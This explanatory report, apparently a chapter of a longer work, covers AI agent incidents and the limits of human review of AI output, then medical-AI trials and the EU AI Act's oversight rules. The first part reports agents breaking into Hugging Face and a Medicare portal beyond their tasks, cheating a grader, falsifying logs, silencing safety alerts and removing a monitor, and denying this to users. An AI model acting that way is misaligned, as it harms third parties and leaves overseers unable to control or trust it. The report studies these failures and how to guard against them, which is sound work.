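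This was a failure of authority, because the assistant acted without permission from anyone entitled to give it. The user got what they wanted, so it was not a failure of expertise, which would be a wrong answer. Some incidents involve both kinds of failure, but the remedies differ. If the travel team books the wrong month, a better-informed member might have prevented it. But a team that followed its expert perfectly could still buy the best available fare with a card it had no permission to use.

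Three better-documented cases involve agents run by OpenAI. They differ in whether narrower permissions, a clearer role or a person's approval would have helped.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access, but they could install software from an internal store.

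OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took passwords, some private data and private source code.

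Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated grader would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Correcting their mistake might have prevented the attack, but the agents would still have cheated on the test.

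These agents organised themselves into a team without anyone telling them to. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work while a few coordinated the rest. They sometimes duplicated work or got in one another's way, but they shared their discoveries readily, unlike the agents in most hidden-profile experiments. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no single agent could have. By using their expertise better, the agents made their unauthorised actions more harmful.

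Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation to continue. OpenAI also quotes agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, so the agents' objections were not a reliable safeguard.

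OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. Its technical report on the incident gives most of these dates:

- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
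- 4–5 July: the agents' activity made the software store crash. Staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- 11–13 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th and announced the break-in on the 16th.
- 19–20 July: another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped the tests.

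The victim therefore noticed the break-in and made it public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

The agents had no permission to do any of this, so a stricter rule would have changed little. Enforcing their isolation would have helped more, because the supposedly isolated agents shared a store with its own internet connection. OpenAI has since removed the store from that environment. The agents' role also clearly specified the only permitted method. OpenAI thinks they lacked a safe option when a task was impossible, and it is now training models to report a broken task or stop.

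Requiring approval would have worked only if software had paused each risky action until someone approved it, because the agents weren't going to ask. OpenAI has a tool like this, which uses a second model to examine risky actions and either block them or ask the user. In early tests, OpenAI found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined, but it was not in use during the evaluation.

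The monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't either. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, which didn't happen in June. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

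Reviewing the records afterwards is also difficult. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples they found were small tests, and OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its own graders and monitors use. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught those agents making errors and describing malicious acts too charitably.

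### The Medicare portal

In the second case, during an internal test in June, OpenAI asked a single agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent went to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around it. It viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

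Nobody noticed at the time. Documents presented to the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show how long the news took to travel:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
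| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching old runs for misbehaviour after the Hugging Face incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the notice to a mailbox meant for tips from the public. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will look into why. The government set up a taskforce, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected one.

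A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because it could reasonably have included an official statistics portal for a question about medical spending. The agent needed permission only to read what the portal offered the public. Its role description could also have stated that a refusal is final, so that "the figure isn't available" counted as an acceptable answer. A refusal is a natural point for the agent to pause and ask a person, since having someone approve every web request would be impractical. More expertise would not have solved the problem, because the agent would still have broken in to get the figure, however accurate it was.

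### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The October cases arose in ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both in detail.

In the first incident, on 3 October, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from feedback that employees had posted in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent was not allowed to post in Slack while searching. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that this rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent working for it agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts, and the subagent complied. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received its alerts. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

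The second case became known on 6 October. A user asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program's design from an existing example. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to say that the monitor should be kept "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents then treated the new wording as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked that the monitor was present with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

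Neither run stopped automatically, and OpenAI did not give either case the severity rating that immediately alerts its security team. It disclosed both on 20 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the behaviour could be what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence. But OpenAI is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

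A clearer role might have helped in the first case, for instance a rule against posting in Slack that exempted safety alerts. In the second case, the rule was clear until an agent reworded it. As in Shen and colleagues' simulated companies, one agent lost a limit when it wrote another's assignment. A workflow can guard against this by copying fixed limits word for word.

Narrower permissions would have been more dependable in both cases. Neither job required the power to change who receives safety alerts or whether a monitor runs. The first case began with a misread instruction, which is partly a failure of expertise, and the subagent had the right answer. But neither agent had the authority to decide whether staff should receive alerts, however well it reasoned.

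Requiring a person's approval for changes to monitoring would also take little effort, because few jobs need such changes. The person would have to see the actual change, since one agent left it out of its report and the other denied it. OpenAI has instead specifically instructed its reviewing model to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements. The company had found several other cases in which a monitored agent started new software with the monitoring off.

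### How incidents come to light

These cases are not a representative sample. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, but the Medicare breach might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not reviewed old runs. OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). All three cases come from OpenAI, which may reflect how thoroughly the company has searched and how much it has disclosed, as well as how its agents behave. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to keep systematic logs.

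There is also no count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, but most of those agents may never have had the opportunity to do anything similar. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra, the model that removed its monitor in October, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful for choosing between the models but doesn't measure how often either one will overstep in real work.

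The Hugging Face and Medicare cases happened in tests with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Customers' agents are therefore probably much less likely to do this than the July incident suggests. This reasoning doesn't apply to the October cases, because those agents were doing real work for staff.

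### OpenAI's halt and review measures

OpenAI responded to the year's incidents with a broader set of controls in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to customers. The most advanced models now train without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the isolated environment so that staff can find its weaknesses first. OpenAI also monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

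By then, isolation had already failed another time. On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that a central control system can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own way to shut down.

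A fast stop control would have made little difference before the July break-in, because the delay came from deciding whether to stop. The 30-minute rule addresses that delay by making a pause the default while staff are unsure. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert. Both measures are for alerts that people ignore or can't explain, so neither covers what happened on 27 June, when staff responded to the alert, correctly traced it to agents exchanging messages, and let the run continue.

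## Experiments on people who review AI output

Having a person in the workflow doesn't guarantee good oversight, as OpenAI's response to the June alert showed. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on when involving a person helps. Most paired one person with one AI system rather than a team of agents, and the person usually saw the AI's answer before making the final decision.

### People, AI and the two together

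Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, few of which used generative AI. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The tasks had different scoring systems, so the researchers converted every difference to a common scale, Hedges' g:

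g = J(M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the average scores being compared, s is the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores), and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 6 points higher than people alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two. The second comparison applies the same standard as strong synergy, which Pappu and colleagues used to judge their teams of agents. The table breaks down this comparison.

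| Experiments | g, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended work such as writing) | +0.19 |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, because it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

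One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows how much the person's own ability matters. Two tasks used the same screen, the same kind of participants and an AI of the same accuracy, but adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on the other. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

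The comparison with the better of the two is slightly biased against the combination, because when two performers are about equally good, the higher of their measured scores tends to be partly luck. The averages also count all errors equally, but a person overseeing high-stakes work may be there mainly to prevent a few very bad ones. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their small average gain could easily be chance.

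### What a reviewer has to add

Reviewers improve a system's results only when they fix more errors than they introduce. For every 100 hotel reviews, people with the AI's advice introduced four more errors than they fixed. In the bird task, they fixed 17 more errors than they introduced.

To correct errors reliably, the reviewer needs a way to judge the output that doesn't depend on the output itself. This may be independent knowledge of the subject, as with the birds, or a fact that the system lacks. For example, a traveller who knows nothing about air fares can still reject the travel team's cheapest flight because it lands after a friend's wedding has started. Like a member of an agent team, a less expert reviewer can contribute if they have different evidence.

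The reviewer also needs time to use that knowledge. Someone with ten seconds to approve an itinerary can check the total price but not whether the connections are realistic. Finally, the reviewer must have the power to refuse, which the analyst agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' simulated security incident lacked. A person with formal authority to refuse may have little power to do so in practice if the company requires a written justification for every refusal but not for approvals.

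### Doctors working with language models

AI has become much better since 2023, so people are less often the stronger performer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar to the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

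The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, compared with both people alone and the better of the two. That supports dividing the work instead of having a person redo the AI's decision, though the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

Medicine has some of the best evidence, because researchers there often assign doctors to conditions at random. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three such trials:

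- In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone.
- In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. They did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.
- Everett and colleagues (2026) tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again the doctors and AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone.

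These trials support giving doctors AI, but they don't show that a doctor's involvement makes the AI more accurate. Doctors in the first trial gained little from a capable AI assistant, so access to good advice isn't enough if people don't know when to follow it.

One exception is a trial on rheumatic diseases, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which students with a language model were more accurate than both the students without one and the model alone. A person therefore doesn't have to be a specialist to improve on the model's accuracy. Less experienced people can also benefit more from a model than specialists do. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists.

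How doctors use the model may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work that found larger benefits when doctors were trained to use AI, or when the model was part of a planned collaboration. But higher average accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that trained doctors are better at rejecting bad advice, which researchers can test only by giving them bad advice.

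### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

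| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. The experimenters also set the 30% error rate, so the study measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often a real product would give it.

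*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability can rarely rise that much). Incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than with no advice. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often, and participants deferred more when the advice was harder to verify. This last finding is a concern for agent teams because their work can be very hard to check. A reviewer can add up the travel team's prices in a minute but would need hours to repeat its search for hotels.

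*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that used real model output and tested pathologists with and without AI assistance. Pathologists did worse by adopting a wrong prediction in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), mostly because the model was rarely wrong. It was wrong in 120 observations, and adopting its errors did harm in 10% of those. Some of the other 108 may have been cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The 0.2% rate would not carry over to a model that makes more mistakes.

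Explanations, the most obvious remedy, have had mixed results. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that showing a visual explanation did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, but this could be only because explanations make people more likely to follow advice that is usually right.

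In the study of rare blood diseases, biased output sharply reduced the doctors' gains, and neither additional step-by-step reasoning nor further analysis by the model made up for the loss. It may help more to give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as the original scan or a test result, so they can check the output against it.

### Physicians who supervise an AI

In most of these experiments, a doctor received advice from an AI. Supervising an AI that does part of the work is closer to what Pappu and colleagues recommend. Two studies have examined this kind of supervision using AMIE, Google's medical system built on a language model.

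The first, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, was a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed complex cases with or without AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. One response mentioned a feature that was not in the heart scan report. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. They also found that AMIE corrected itself when they asked about a hallucination.

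Questioning a doubtful claim is an easy remedy, but the trial did not establish how often questioning would also make AMIE abandon a correct claim. The 6.5% figure comes from the supervising cardiologists, so it can't include anything they failed to notice. The trial supports supervised use but provides little evidence about unsupervised use, which it did not test.

In the second study, AMIE talked to real patients before their appointments at a clinic in Boston. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that clinicians monitored the 98 conversations and never had to stop one for safety. They flagged one hallucination and added a clarification in five cases.

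No stops in 98 conversations is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk because, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints. Each patient then saw a clinician, so AMIE's suggestions were not final.

The patient's final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. The list could be a useful reminder for a doctor, but software that acted on the first suggestion alone would often be wrong. Doctors also wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE, but they had the complete medical record and the results of a physical examination, which AMIE lacked.

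The supervision took a lot of clinicians' time because someone watched every conversation live. A hospital would be tempted to have one doctor watch twenty conversations at once, but the study can't show whether that doctor would notice the same problems.

In Google DeepMind's "AI co-clinician", a second agent, the planner, does some of the monitoring. It watches the conversation and keeps the agent that talks to the patient within safe limits, under a doctor's authority. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports a randomised simulation with 20 invented cases and 120 video consultations. Experienced doctors did better than the system, especially at noticing critical warning signs, so the planner did not replace the doctor where supervision matters most. Doctors preferred the system's written answers to GPT-5.4's by 63 to 30, but this doesn't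 show that two agents are better than one, because the system uses the two agents only in conversations with patients.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the most prominent medical system with specified roles. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared it with generalist physicians on simulated cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians were right 36.1% of the time. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could use reference materials but worked alone.

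*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in an earlier version of the study. A case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. A third model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be largely the same.

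One language model plays all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
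- Dr. Checklist checks that the tests have valid names and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The roles in MAI-DxO are closer to procedures than to job titles. Dr. Challenger's instructions, for example, are to propose tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis, which a title such as "senior physician" would not imply. Since one model plays every role, some researchers would call MAI-DxO a single agent with a structured prompt.

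Microsoft also tested models without the panel, using a short prompt that told them to ask questions and order tests. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Inc. Russia reports the results for GPT-5.5. The figures for o3 come from the 2025 version. All the results are for the very hard cases and include the estimated cost of visits and tests where available.

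| Model | Short prompt | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% ($7,850) | 79.9% ($2,397) or 85.5% ($7,184), depending on settings |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% ($8,400) | about 83% (about $5,400) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87%, at slightly lower cost |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |

With GPT-5, the panel added about four points, so most of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians comes from the underlying model. For o3 and GPT-5, the panel's clearest benefit was avoiding unnecessary tests. The panel helped the weaker Gemini model much more, but Gemini with the panel still did worse than GPT-5 without it. On the emergency cases, the panel did not significantly improve GPT-5's results, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

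The comparison favours the panel somewhat. The short prompt gave a model no procedure, so the gain could come from having instructions rather than from dividing them among roles. GPT-5.5 did worse than the older GPT-5 with that prompt, which suggests the prompt did not show the newer model's full ability. Nori and colleagues also credit cost estimates and the combination of several model responses for part of the improvement. A fairer test of the roles would compare the panel with a single agent that had the same instructions in one list, the same cost estimates and the same number of attempts.

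### Why simulated accuracy doesn't show that unsupervised use is safe

MAI-DxO's results are strong evidence that AI can diagnose more accurately than a generalist working alone from a written case, but much weaker evidence that a hospital could operate without the doctor, even if the scores were the same in practice.

Every journal case ends in a diagnosis that was worth publishing. A system that tends to suspect rare diseases would do well on such cases, but it could send many patients with ordinary sore throats for needless biopsies. The emergency cases are more typical, but they too leave out most visits. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, they include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and exclude those who went straight to intensive care. The test therefore doesn't show how often the system would wrongly send someone home or raise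 a false alarm about a healthy person.

The simulated patient is also unusually easy to deal with, because the gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language and nobody has to notice that the patient looks grey or is hiding something. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper generates one that fits the case. Nori and colleagues had good reason to do this, because replying "not available" would have revealed which tests were unlikely to lead to the diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found problems with only eight. But a made-up result, even a plausible one, can't show what the test would have found in that patient.

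Some of the reference diagnoses were wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and changed the reference diagnosis in 13. These errors may have lowered the system's score as easily as raised it, and they make small differences hard to interpret.

Finally, the study did not measure whether the treatment would be safe or what happened to the patient. It also counted every wrong diagnosis equally, so confusing two harmless rashes would count the same as missing a heart attack. At 83% accuracy, about one diagnosis in six is wrong, and safety depends on which ones and on whether someone notices in time. The study did not test a doctor working with MAI-DxO, so it can't show whether supervision would catch those errors or, as in the trials with GPT-4, fail to improve on the AI alone. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which consenting patients will use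 the system alongside their normal care. Researchers can then compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

### How much people can review

The experiments gave each reviewer a manageable number of cases, but at work the number grows with the agents' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

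The company roughly reached its target after ten months, in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
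| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment doubled. It seems that each person had a roughly fixed capacity for careful review, and that the extra work received a quick approval, an automated review or both. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since good code may need no comment. But the code is unlikely to have improved by just enough to keep the number of commented reviews per person the same.

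The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix for the same project than a new feature. This is the study's best evidence that the lost review had little value. However, the revert rate only counts problems that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. He and colleagues warn that measures like these miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Their data also come from one company with unlimited AI budgets, where automated reviewers may have caught some of what people missed.

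Open-source projects show a similar decline where automation is greatest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed a steady 80% or so of the changes without signs of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share reviewed fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation can explain only part of why their rate is so low.

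*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Two thirds came from contributors who did not own the code, and projects accepted these faster and with less scrutiny than work by core members. One would expect the opposite if reviewers focused on the changes that most needed checking.

People who supervise agents may have the same difficulty with permission requests. They may develop approval fatigue, approving requests with less attention as the requests become more frequent. The comment-free approvals at He and colleagues' company are consistent with this, though reviewing code is usually a bigger task than deciding whether an agent may run a command.

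A high approval rate alone can't prove that reviewers are fatigued. If 2% of an agent's requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A company could tell the two apart by occasionally inserting a harmful request that its software will block even if the reviewer approves it, much as Dratsch and colleagues inserted wrong ratings. The share of these requests that reviewers refuse would measure how much protection the reviewers provide.

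### Nominal review and better review

Critics of human oversight can use these results to argue that much of it is nominal. Reviewers approve most of what they see, bad advice misleads even experts, and on many tasks the AI alone does better than the AI with a person. Nominal review may also do harm if it makes others less careful. A manager who believes a doctor has checked every recommendation is less likely to pay for a better test of the system. The argument is strongest where the AI is more accurate than the available reviewers, both have the same information, and mistakes are easy to undo.

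People usually argue that poor review should be improved, and some evidence supports this. Cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations, and combinations of people and AI did better when each had a separate part of the work. The radiologists in the mammography study did poorly, but they saw the suggestion along with the scan and had no later test result that could expose the error. We can therefore infer little from their performance about reviewers who have better evidence.

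But better review takes time, and the reviewers studied by He and colleagues did not do more of it when their workload doubled. A company that wants everything reviewed carefully would have to hire reviewers in proportion to its agents' output, which would cancel much of the benefit of using agents. Otherwise, it has to review less of the work. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person, to set targets for how thoroughly changes are reviewed as well as how many, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads any more.

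## Where law and official guidance require a person

A company can't always choose which of its agents' decisions go unreviewed. Some laws require that a person make certain decisions or be able to stop the system, even when the software is more accurate than its reviewers.

### Better results, or something people are owed

One reason to involve a person is that they might catch errors, though the trials with doctors suggest that human review often doesn't help when the AI is better at the task than the person. Another is that the people affected by a decision may be owed a person's involvement, whether or not it improves accuracy.

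A person may be needed even when software makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a lender's software judges 97% of loan applications correctly, and its loan officers would judge 94% correctly. An applicant whom the software has confused with someone of the same name still needs someone who has to explain the refusal (accountability) and someone with the power to reverse it (contestability). Consent can matter too, since a patient who agreed to see a therapist hasn't agreed to receive therapy from a program.

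Few of these laws and guidelines require a person to approve every decision in advance. A lender, for example, can name a manager who is responsible for the software, and it can hear appeals. If five applicants in 100 appeal, staff can spend 20 times as long on each appeal as they could if they reviewed every application. But appeals help only people who know they can appeal, and they come too late for someone police have already arrested because of a mistaken face match.

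### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law covers, such as some medical devices. A team that assesses loan applicants is high-risk, but the travel team is not, however much it spends.

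Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
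- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The last requirement is harder to meet with a team than with one agent. A lender's team, for example, would not be in a safe state if an overseer stopped it after one agent had sent the money but before another had recorded the loan.

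Article 14 generally requires that people be able to step in, not that they approve each decision. Under Article 14 alone, a lender's agents could refuse thousands of applications without an officer reading any of them, provided the oversight matched the risks and the system's autonomy.

The article also sets no limit on how many errors an overseer may miss. An overseer can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, so it is unclear how a company would prove that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options that range from checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that the staff have had training, but measuring how many wrong recommendations they catch would require an experiment.

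The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station's cameras with a list of names. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. An explanatory recital in the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows one of them to be the system's operator.

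Two checkers who each wrongly confirm 20% of false matches would both confirm 4% of them if their errors were independent, and probably more when they look at the same blurred image. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do some of the worst harm.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by product-safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

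Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling that model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

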